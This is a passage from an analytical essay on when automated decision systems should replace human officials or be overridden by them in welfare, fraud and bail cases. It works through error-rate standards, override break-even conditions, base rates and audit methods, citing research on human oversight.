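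A different standard requires errors so rare that the machine can run with nobody watching. Whether a machine meets it depends on how many decisions the machine makes and how much damage each error causes, not on how well people do the task. An error rate of 0.1% over two million decisions a year means 2,000 wrong decisions. That may be fine if each one delays a letter by a day, but intolerable if each one makes a family lose its home. A machine can meet this standard and still be worse than people. Suppose careful clerks misread one postcode in a million and a scanner misreads one in 100,000. The scanner makes ten times as many mistakes, but watching it is still hardly worth anyone's time. Zerilli and colleagues need this standard for their argument about complacency, because a reviewer can harmlessly stop looking only if errors are very rare.

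The person about to be judged may instead want the machine to do no worse on people like them, or to make no more of the kind of mistake that would hurt them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 700 come from eligible families. Officials get 100 wrong, refusing 35 eligible families and paying 65 ineligible ones. A machine gets 60 wrong, refusing 56 eligible families and paying four ineligible ones. The machine makes 40% fewer errors overall but refuses 21 more eligible families.

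Comparing groups is harder. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, explains that studies of bail tools show the usual measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once. Suppose that there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and that 500 in the first and 200 in the second would miss their court date if released. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of those who would miss court, and 80% of the people it flags would indeed miss it. In the first group, the tool flags 500 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who would have turned up. In the second, it flags 200 people and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 who would have turned up. A defendant who would have turned up therefore has a 20% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 5% chance in the second, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both.

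The no-worse standard can still be met, because it requires only that each group do at least as well as it does under human decision-makers. If judges wrongly flag 30% of reliable defendants in the first group and 10% in the second, the tool is an improvement for both.

The practical obstacle is that comparing many groups makes a false alarm likely. Suppose an auditor compares the machine with officials for 20 separate groups, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Even if the machine is as good as the officials for every group, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem worse off. An agency would do better to name the groups it is worried about beforehand, and to check more cases before it acts on a bad result.

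Huq considers unequal errors a serious concern but not a reason to go back to human decisions, since people can produce the same inequality while making more errors. That is true, but an agency has to measure whether its own officials do this.

### Leaving the machine alone

Zerilli and colleagues accept that people should leave a machine alone if it meets the standard. Where a machine handles its part of a task better, they want the human to be "effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", and perhaps in many cases not even to know what those outputs are.

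Requiring a machine to err less than a person before it decides is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person should be able to override any automated decision. If the machine's errors are extremely rare, even an excellent reviewer spends nearly all her time confirming correct decisions, and a less accurate one may do more harm than good. An agency that insists on universal override may have to accept some extra errors.

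The conflict is smaller than it looks, though, because the argument is about people who monitor machines. An official who opens a file because the claimant has complained, by contrast, has a reason to look and often a new document to read. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that research on human control, including the paper by Zerilli and colleagues, usually centres on the professional using the system. Ji asks whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

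Zerilli and colleagues also assume that effective human control is always desirable, which for them includes the ability to correct or stop a system before its worst effects occur. The two positions are compatible if people keep control of the system as a whole but staff don't second-guess its individual outputs.

Appeals can make things worse too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved. If reviewers correct 80 wrong grades but raise 120 right ones, there are 40 more wrong grades than before. The essay concludes that review should focus on the tool's overall performance and how to improve it, not only on individual cases. But better software next year won't help a pupil who loses a university place this year. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual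 right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the American guarantee of fair procedure), in addition to regulation of whole systems. That seems the better answer, although reviewers must also be good at rejecting weak appeals, as the parents' example illustrates.

### Why ask for more than parity?

There are several reasons to want a machine to make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, even if one that only matched them would presumably be quicker and cheaper.

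Mistakes spread further when a machine makes them. An official who misreads a rule harms the claimants she handles, but a machine that applies the same misreading harms every claimant in that position. Applying again also doesn't help if the machine always gives the same answer to the same facts. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants and their mistakes are unrelated, an eligible claimant who applies twice has a one in 400 chance of being refused both times. With such a machine and the same error rate, the chance is one in 20. The real gap is smaller, because officials share training and guidance and so tend to make similar mistakes.

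On the other hand, a uniform mistake is easier to correct once somebody has found it. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, a 2024 essay in The Regulatory Review. He writes that developers can in principle correct a machine's bias mathematically, while people's biases can be very hard to root out. However, a bias that nobody has noticed will stay in the system.

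People may also find it harder to get a machine's mistake corrected. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Yet Huq doubts that machines are more opaque than people. The police typically give no explicit justification for stopping someone in the street, nor does the US Supreme Court for declining to hear a case. These examples show that human decisions can be opaque, but they are a poor reason to make welfare decisions more so.

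Another reason to require a machine to err less than people is that a test only estimates its error rate. Suppose officials get 10% of cases wrong, and a machine gets 21 wrong in a test of 300, or 7%. With a sample of that size, the machine's true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 10%, so it may be hardly better than the officials. An agency that wants to be confident of an improvement has to run a larger test or require a larger gap between the two error rates.

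Finally, people may not tolerate a machine that is only as accurate as a person. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved in automated systems partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and, under community pressure, returned to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. This suggests that even a clearly better machine can lose public support. Giving in to such pressure can also do harm, because crews who guess wrong more often dig more useless holes while other residents wait.

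### The cost of waiting, and the case against a right to a human decision

Every extra requirement a machine must meet before it is used means relying on people for longer. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, its officials get 10% wrong, and a machine would get 7% wrong. If the agency waits three years for a better machine, it makes 9,000 more mistakes than if it had used the first one immediately. Langford (2020) argues more generally that critics of automation should consider the trade-offs between human and machine failure.

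This is a strong objection to waiting for near perfection, but a weaker one to Zerilli and colleagues' recommendations as a whole. In the meantime, the agency could avoid some of those 9,000 mistakes by automating only the parts that already work well, or by letting the machine make only grants.

Huq goes further and asks whether anyone should have a right to a human decision at all. He considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to decide in a reasoned and individual way, and effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

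He observes that American law guarantees a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision for each person. For high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, he thinks machines will often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than most people do. Where that's true, a right to a human decision would make errors more likely.

Other rights might fit the problem better, such as the "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that Huq tentatively proposes. At a minimum, he means a decision from a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards of performance. (Statisticians use "well-calibrated" more narrowly, for forecasts where events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time.) But industry standards could be lower than what a competent official achieves, so a machine could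 meet this minimum and still make more mistakes than the people it replaced. Huq himself says that many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed. He leaves the detailed requirements for later work, and a comparison with competent officials would be an obvious one to add.

Coglianese agrees that machines should be judged by comparison with people. He argues that if machines work better, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to lower-quality human decisions, and that in time people may demand a right to machine decisions instead. As evidence that people can like automation, he mentions eBay's automated tool for settling disputes. Customers who use it are more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute. That might be because the tool is good, or because people who trade a lot on eBay have more disputes. eBay customers can also take their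 business elsewhere, which someone claiming a benefit cannot do.

### What override is for when the machine is right

A claimant may want a person to look at her case even if the machine got it right, because many people care about being heard. Huq is sceptical that this supports a right to a human decision, partly because defendants in criminal trials mostly let their lawyers speak for them. He also thinks an automated decision can be easier on a welfare claimant, since an official is a powerful stranger who rapidly assesses her flaws and may dislike her.

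The comparison with lawyers shows that people will let someone else speak for them, which is not quite the same as accepting that nobody will listen. A claimant who would find it humiliating to face an official can choose not to appeal. A right to a hearing on request suits both those who want a hearing and those who don't, whereas a compulsory interview would not.

Accountability is another reason. Koulu's *Human Control over Automation* (2020) describes legal writers who want a person in control because the law assigns responsibility to people. Others connect human participation with democratic legitimacy. John Danaher, for instance, holds that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Koulu considers the European Union's policy focus on human control insufficient and misguided, because research has shown that such control can work very badly.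 She still finds an inherent link between human agency and the legitimacy of legal decisions.

This supports having somebody answerable for each decision, but it less clearly supports making that person a reviewer. An official who approves hundreds of decisions a day without time to read them can take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance to prevent. It would often be fairer to hold responsible whoever approved the system and set its threshold.

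The need for mercy is a better reason to allow human override. Suppose a mother loses a payment because she missed a deadline while her child was in intensive care, and the rule allows no exceptions. The machine has made no mistake, so the case won't appear in any error rate. The mother needs someone with the authority to make an exception. Officials with that authority will probably use it unevenly, because some claimants plead better than others. An agency can limit the damage by allowing exceptions only in the claimant's favour and by publishing the reasons for them, with names removed.

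Sometimes the rule itself is the problem. Huq notes that developers have to specify a machine's goal completely, while human discretion can leave legal criteria open and let the law adapt. He replies that other institutions, such as courts, could provide the same flexibility. They could, but a court needs someone to bring it a case, and an official who sees the same absurd refusal every week is well placed to notice that the rule is faulty.

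Huq argued in 2020 that decisions with an ethical component should not be automated, because machine learning couldn't make them effectively then or in the foreseeable future. Coglianese acknowledges that the technology has changed dramatically since then. A stronger reason to exclude these decisions is that some moral questions have no agreed answer, so nobody can show that a machine makes fewer errors on them than a person does.

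These reasons support different kinds of protection. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper on law and ethics, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions beforehand, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. People who want to be heard or to ask for mercy need only the right to contest. Those who opt out accept the officials' error rate, which is reasonable when they bear most of the risk themselves. Opting out is harder to defend for bail, where a wrong release can hurt someone else. Excluding machines makes most sense where the decision depends on a moral judgment.

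### Whether a human reviewer makes a decision seem fairer

Human oversight requirements have become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms around the world, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). One hope is that oversight will make the decisions seem fairer to the people affected.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues tested this with a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one the city of Amsterdam had proposed. They first interviewed 21 holiday-rental landlords about what they wanted from the decision-maker. They then ran an online experiment in which 223 participants read about a city that used either a fully automated system or a person working with one. The scenarios also varied whether the system followed fixed rules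 or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability and goodwill higher when it included a person, and an exploratory analysis suggested the same for integrity. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect on their own. People who rated ability and integrity higher also tended to consider the process fairer, and the analysis suggests that including a person makes the process seem fairer by raising those two ratings. However, the participants were judging an imaginary city, and a landlord facing a real fine might feel differently.

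Earlier results were mixed. Yurrita and colleagues describe two studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with a human supervisor. The person supervised every decision in one study and only the machine's low-confidence decisions in the other. A study by Nagtegaal, in which the person weighed the machine's output as advice, found that human involvement could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. People may see a procedure as fairer when a person makes the decision rather than supervising a machine, but these studies are too few and too different in design to establish that.

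*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept the use of AI when a person is involved, and that even a purely symbolic human role can make it feel more familiar. In its example, a hospital doctor approves the treatment plans of a fictional system called DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more, even if the doctor can't explain them or has no authority to change them. An agency therefore can't treat a rise in perceived fairness as evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

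An agency also cannot infer from people's preference for human involvement how many machine errors they would accept. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care can include a human doctor on a screen. Yurrita and colleagues measured perceived fairness, not tolerance for error. To find that limit, researchers would have to tell people how often officials get such cases wrong, then ask how often a machine could get them wrong before they would want the officials back. They should ask about wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, because someone who would accept a machine overpaying a stranger might not accept it refusing their own claim.

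## When an override lowers the error rate

A reviewer can make decisions seem fairer without making them more accurate. Whether she improves accuracy depends on three rates, at least for decisions with only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim.

### The break-even condition

Call the machine's error rate m. The catch rate, s, is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct decisions that she overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong decision always makes it right, and overriding a correct one always makes it wrong. The errors left at the end are the machine's mistakes that she missed plus the mistakes that she introduced:

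final error rate = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)f

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) give the same relation in terms of accuracy in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Final accuracy is the share of recommendations that people correctly follow plus the share they correctly override. Researchers often call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, as the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does.

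Overrides lower the error rate if the reviewer removes more mistakes than she adds, so ms must be greater than (1 − m)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

s/f > (1 − m)/m

The right-hand side is the number of correct decisions the machine makes for each wrong one. Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of wrong decisions and overrides 5% of correct ones, so that s/f is 10. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, it makes nine correct decisions for each wrong one, and the reviewer lowers the error rate to 9.5%. If it errs in 2% of cases, it makes 49 correct decisions for each wrong one, and the same reviewer raises the error rate to 5.9%, because she has far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions to wrongly override. She lowers the error rate only if the machine errs in more than about 9% of cases.

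Overrides lower the error rate when more than half of them are right, which an agency can check by auditing a sample. The reviewer described earlier made 30 overrides, 20 of them correct. She removed 20 errors and added ten, so her overrides helped, however many errors she missed. Counting the missed errors helps show how much a better reviewer could achieve.

Counting overrides without checking whether they were correct reveals very little. In a lending experiment reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), the machine was right about eight of 12 loan applications. A participant who overrode it four times could have got all 12 right or only four, depending on which decisions she overrode.

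Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the reviewer's judgment. Suppose a machine gets 10% of decisions wrong. If the reviewer reverses 10% of its decisions at random, the error rate becomes 18%. If her manager then persuades her to reverse only 5% at random, the rate falls to 14%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends looking separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect outputs.

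### A reviewer who is worse than the machine

In-Mind describes a fictional DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. It also raises the question of how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right diagnoses from its wrong ones, which the two averages don't answer.

They do determine the final error rate if a doctor ignores DocBot and decides every case afresh. It is then her own error rate, h. If her mistakes are independent of the machine's, she catches a fraction 1 − h of its errors and wrongly overrides a fraction h of its correct decisions, so the formula gives mh + (1 − m)h = h. The result is the same if she and the machine tend to err on the same cases, because every final decision is still hers.

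But a doctor could demand more evidence before overriding DocBot, instead of overriding it whenever she would have answered differently. The table shows what could happen if she did, using invented rates for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

| When the doctor overrides | Catch rate | False override rate | Final error rate if the machine errs in 2% of cases | If it errs in 10% | If it errs in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
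| Whenever she disagrees | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| When she is fairly sure | 50% | 5% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 23% |
| When she is very sure | 30% | 1% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 28.6% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 40% |

The doctor errs twice as often as the machine with a 10% error rate, but she still improves on its decisions if she overrides it only when she is at least fairly sure. With the 40% machine she should trust her own answer, and with the 2% machine she should leave the decisions alone unless she can be even more selective. Comparing the overall error rates of human and machine is therefore enough to decide whether one should replace the other entirely, but not whether the human should be able to correct the machine some of the time.

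The trade-off in the table also appears in signal detection, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A reviewer who demands less evidence before overriding catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To improve both rates at once, she has to get better at telling the cases apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from following a machine too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. An agency can reduce the first loss by changing its instructions to reviewers, but reducing the second usually takes better evidence, more time or more skill.

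Real reviewers may fall well short of the doctor in the table. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where an AI model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so their false override rate was 23% and their catch rate was 39%. On yes-or-no decisions, reviewers with those rates would help only if the machine erred in more than 37% of cases. People who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 29% of the time. When a decision has more than two possible answers, such as the amount of a benefit, a catch lowers the error rate only if the reviewer also finds the right answer.

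### Reviewing every claim or only the flagged ones

An agency can make its reviewers' overrides more likely to lower the error rate by choosing which decisions they review. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. A machine flags 90% of the fraudulent claims (450) and 5% of the honest ones (475), and the agency refuses every flagged claim. The machine also misses 50 fraudulent claims, so it makes 525 errors in total, an error rate of 5.25%. Yet 51% of its flags (475 of 925) are wrong, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 19 to 1.

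The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same machine would flag 90 of them and 495 honest ones, and 85% of its flags would be wrong.

Now the original 10,000 claims go to reviewers who catch 50% of wrong decisions and override 5% of correct ones. The formula assumes that these two rates stay the same no matter which claims they review.

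| What the reviewers check | Honest claims refused | Fraudulent claims paid | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 475 | 50 | 5.25% |
| All 10,000 claims | about 689 | about 48 | about 7.4% |
| Only the 925 flagged claims | about 238 | about 73 | 3.1% |

Among the flagged claims, the machine is wrong slightly more often than right, so even a mediocre reviewer improves the result. Among the 9,075 unflagged claims, it makes about 180 correct decisions for each wrong one. The reviewers catch 25 more fraudulent claims there but also refuse about 451 honest claimants whom the machine would have paid.

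Reviewers may well be much worse than this, since an honest claim that looks odd to the machine may look odd to an official too. But even if they caught only 10% of the wrong flags, reviewing flags would still lower the overall error rate, from 5.25% to 5%. The case against reviewing unflagged claims is easier to overturn. If officials refused these claims only on hard proof, their false override rate might be far below 5%. Assuming they still caught half the fraud, the rate would have to be below about 0.3% for them to correct more errors than they caused.

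The example also shows why an error rate needs a baseline. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test should produce more correct decisions than base rates alone would. The fraud machine fails that requirement, because it makes 525 errors and an agency that paid every claim without looking would make 500. When reviewers check the machine's flags, errors fall to 310.

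### When one kind of error is worse

Few people would conclude that the agency should stop looking for fraud, because paying a fraudulent claim and refusing an honest one are different kinds of harm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) therefore assigns a separate loss to each combination of decision and outcome. In its bail example, requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime can count for more or less than releasing someone who does.

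In the fraud example, the machine alone refuses 475 honest claims in order to stop 450 fraudulent ones. This is better than paying every claim if a fraudulent payment is at least 1.06 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. When officials review the flagged claims, they approve about 238 of the honest ones and about 23 of the fraudulent ones. Their review is worthwhile unless a fraudulent payment is more than about 10.6 times as bad. Reviewing the unflagged claims makes sense only if a fraudulent payment is more than 18 times as bad.

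An agency that worries mostly about honest claimants should therefore review the claims it flagged, and one that thinks fraud is far worse might review the claims that passed. Somebody has to choose the weights, and leaving them out treats both errors as equally bad. A single weight for each kind of error is also crude, because losing £100 hurts a family with no savings more than it hurts a family with some.

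### The cost of the review itself

Reviewing the 925 flags prevents 215 errors, or about one for every 4.3 reviews. At 20 minutes per review, preventing one error takes nearly an hour and a half of an official's time. The review is worthwhile if preventing an average error is worth more than that time.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explores costs like these for SNAP, the programme that helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of SNAP spending wrong will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The paper simulates a process in which a caseworker decides a claim, an AI system flags possible mistakes in the decision, and an experienced official checks them before any money goes out. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, while searching one part of a file for unknown errors takes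 ten. To get below 6%, a typical state that only searched the files most likely to contain errors would spend about seven times as much on reviews as one that also used flags.

Checking flags alone was not enough, because software that reads a claimant's documents can't flag a job she never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or more, checking only flags brought 19 below the threshold. Adding searches of unflagged files raised that number to 26.

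These results all depend on rates that Chohlas-Wood assumed, and nobody has yet shown that an AI system can find SNAP errors this reliably. The simulation also leaves out false overrides. A check either corrects an error or changes nothing, so f is zero and a review can waste money but never raise the error rate. The reviews would look less attractive if officials sometimes changed payments that were already right.

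A machine's accuracy does not determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system may have needed less review because its mistakes were easier to pick out.

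### Rare errors

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's catch rate stays constant as the machine improves. It probably falls, because people tend to relax when a machine is usually right. Even people working without a machine miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

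But the students also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare. If reviewers of a machine behave similarly, both s and f fall as its errors become rarer, which could raise or lower the final error rate. In the earlier example, a reviewer with constant rates raised the error rate from the machine's 2% to 5.9%. If her catch rate fell from 50% to 20% and her false override rate from 5% to 1%, the final error rate would be about 2.6%. If her false override rate fell to 0.3% instead, it would be about 1.9%, slightly lower than the machine's alone. The formula with constant rates may therefore exaggerate how much reviewers worsen a very accurate machine's results. Some of the students' caution was also reasonable, because they knew what share of the cells were cancerous, and someone who knows that a problem is rare should want stronger evidence before reporting it.

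Adding reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem. Epping and colleagues found that when most individuals missed a rare cell, deciding by majority vote raised the miss rate further. Three independent reviewers who each miss 60% of the machine's errors will together miss about 65% if they decide by majority. If any one of them can override the machine, they will miss only about 22%, but if each wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions, the group will wrongly override about 14%.

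*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses how much AI output people can verify, cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. It also gives an example of why the number of errors matters as well as the rate. If AI tools triple the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, it makes 50% more harmful approvals.

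### The broken leg

The best reason to override an accurate machine is to have information that it lacks. In a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The professor's doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula at that point, however good its record.

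The broken leg is private information, and it doesn't show that the formula is bad. The formula may be right about nine professors in ten, but hardly any of them have just broken a leg.

Most private information is much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Before the doctor calls, the odds are nine to one that the professor will go. A new fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when the formula is wrong as on nights when it is right. This is the break-even condition for a reviewer, applied to a fact. A broken leg might be hundreds of times as common on the nights when the formula is wrong. But suppose the professor only looked tired this afternoon, and that he looks tired twice as often before nights when he stays at home as before nights when he goes. His chance of going falls from 90% to about 82%, so the formula's answer should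 stand. Against a machine that errs in 2% of cases, the fact has to be more than 49 times as common when the machine is wrong.

A letter can be strong enough evidence for an override to lower the error rate. Suppose the father in Glasgow had faced a machine that, unlike the Scottish one, could refuse claims, and that 10% of its refusals were wrong. Suppose also 60% of wrongly refused parents could produce a school's letter naming them as the main carer, but only 1% of correctly refused parents could. Given such a letter, the chance that a refusal was wrong would rise from 10% to about 87%.

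The fact also has to be one the machine hasn't already used. An official may want to override a score because the claimant has irregular earnings. If the score already accounts for those earnings, she counts them twice by overriding it. Reviewers can avoid this only if they know what information the machine used.

People may override too often because they mistake unhelpful information for a broken leg. A claimant's manner in an interview, which the machine can't take into account, can feel decisive without predicting anything. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found suggestive evidence that some bail judges use private information well, while others mostly add noise. An agency can ask reviewers to name the fact that justifies an override, then check how often overrides based on that kind of fact are right.

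### Deciding a single case

A reviewer with one file in front of her should override the machine when the expected harm of following it exceeds the expected harm of departing from it. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, given everything she knows, including the machine's record. She should override if:

p × (harm of following a wrong decision) > (1 − p) × (harm of departing from a correct one)

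If a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant do equal harm, an official should override the machine when it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, she should override a refusal when the chance that it is wrong is above 20%, but a grant only when that chance is above 80%. Suppose the machine gets 10% of each kind of decision wrong. A fact then justifies overriding a refusal if it is more than 2.25 times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones, but to justify overriding a grant it must be more than 36 times as common among wrong grants as among correct ones. This supports letting officials reverse refusals more freely than grants, but only for those who accept that wrongful refusals do more harm.

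Until an official learns something that sets a person apart from his group, she has no better number than the group's rate, and if she departs from it on a hunch she will usually do worse over many cases. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes, thought it a fatal mistake to reason that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents do. Allport was right that a particular boy's prospects may differ from the average, which is a reason to find out more about him.

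In practice, reviewers can also misjudge p. An official who feels 60% sure that the machine is wrong, but is right only 30% of the time when she feels that way, will raise the error rate by following the rule. An agency can compare reviewers' stated confidence with audited results and tell overconfident reviewers to require more evidence before overriding.

She can also look for more evidence before choosing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine has wrongly refused a year of Scottish Child Payment for one child, worth about £1,412. Counting only the money, the family's expected loss if she follows the machine is about £141. The public's expected loss if she pays the claim without checking is about £1,271. If a 20-minute phone call to the school would settle the matter and cost perhaps £10 in staff time, she should make the call first.

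## Comparisons of machine and human error rates

An official can check whether the machine was wrong about one claim by phoning the school, but comparing its error rate with that of people in general requires deciding which people to compare it with, which cases to test them on, which mistakes to count and who determines the right answer. Depending on those choices, the same machine can look far better than people or slightly worse.

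### Choosing the people and the cases

Suppose an agency's officials get 10% of claims wrong on average, but its most experienced specialists get 4% wrong and the temporary staff who handle the backlog get 15% wrong. A machine that gets 7% wrong makes fewer errors than the average official but more than the specialists. If the machine will replace the temporary staff, their 15% error rate is the comparison that matters most to claimants. If the agency could have given the backlog to specialists instead, claimants can reasonably ask why it didn't.

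In some places, machines do work that no person would otherwise do. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. In an early test, it scored a patient with tuberculosis above one without it about 84% of the time. A good radiologist might do better, but many of these patients would not have had access to one. That is a reason to use the software, though patients still need to know how often it misses the disease.

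A fair comparison also requires people and the machine to decide the same cases. Under grant-only automation, staff get the claims that the machine couldn't accept, which tend to be harder. If the machine gets 1% of the easy claims wrong and staff get 5% of the hard ones wrong, the machine seems to err one-fifth as often. But if staff would have got only 0.5% of the easy claims wrong, the machine is worse than they are at deciding those claims.

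### When a person and a machine disagree

When a person and a machine disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm, criticises rules on human review for implying that the person is always right. It gives the example of a dermatologist and a machine that are each right about 90% of moles but make different mistakes. A biopsy can settle who was right about a mole, but many other decisions, such as who deserves a job interview, may have no correct answer.

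When a decision has only two options and one is correct, an auditor can find out whether a person or a machine errs less by checking only the cases where they disagree. Say an official and a machine each decide the same 1,000 claims and disagree on 100. Independent experts examine those 100 and find that the machine was right in 60 and the official in 40. The machine made 20 fewer errors, since any errors they shared add equally to both totals. The auditor still doesn't know either error rate, because nobody has checked the 900 claims on which they agreed. If both were right on all 900, the machine erred in 4% of cases and the official in 6%, but if both were wrong on 100 of them, the rates are 14% and 16%.

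A 60–40 split is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 18 if the two were equally good.

The experts shouldn't know which answer came from the machine, in case they favour one side. Treating the official's own answer as correct is even worse, because every disagreement then counts as a machine error and the machine can never score better than the official. New Zealand's accident insurer tested its model against the agency's own decisions, which could show that the model followed existing practice but not that it was better than the staff.

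### Outcomes that nobody sees

With bail, even a panel of experts can't always find the right answer. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 140 of those released. The other 300 stay in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have committed a crime. If a tool would have released 50 of those 300, there is no record of whether it would have been right. This is called the selective labels problem, and lenders have it too, because they never learn whether someone they refused would have repaid.

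Testing the tool only on the 700 people whom the judge released can miss some of its mistakes, because she may have held other defendants for reasons that aren't in the data. For example, she may have held a man with no criminal record because he threatened a witness in the courtroom. The tool has data only on his clean record, and most people with clean records whom she released stayed out of trouble, so it rates him as safe. The test won't reveal this mistake because he was not released.

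A lender can check whether its refusals are correct by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, but few courts would release defendants at random. Waiting longer helps when every case eventually produces an outcome, as when a tumour that a screening test missed is later found, but it cannot show what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

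Ben-Michael and colleagues show how a randomised trial can help compare machine and human error rates without releasing anyone at random. The trial randomises whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation in each case, and the judge still makes every decision.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 130 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 590 |
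| Held | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody can observe N, but random assignment makes it about the same for both groups. Without the tool, the judge released 560 of these people and wrongly held the other N − 560. She also wrongly released 140 people, for a total of N − 420 errors. With the tool, she wrongly held N − 590 people and wrongly released 130, for a total of N − 460. N cancels when we subtract one total from the other, so the tool prevented about 40 errors, even though we can't work out either group's error rate.

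This treats a wrongful release and a wrongful detention as equally bad, and it assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. The method also doesn't fully work for a tool that decides alone. Because the tool didn't decide any of the cases in the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for how much better or worse it would be than the judge, although the range is sometimes narrow enough to show which is better.

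### From clinical judgment to bail

Comparisons of this kind are much older than machine learning. In the 1954 book with the broken-leg example, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis.

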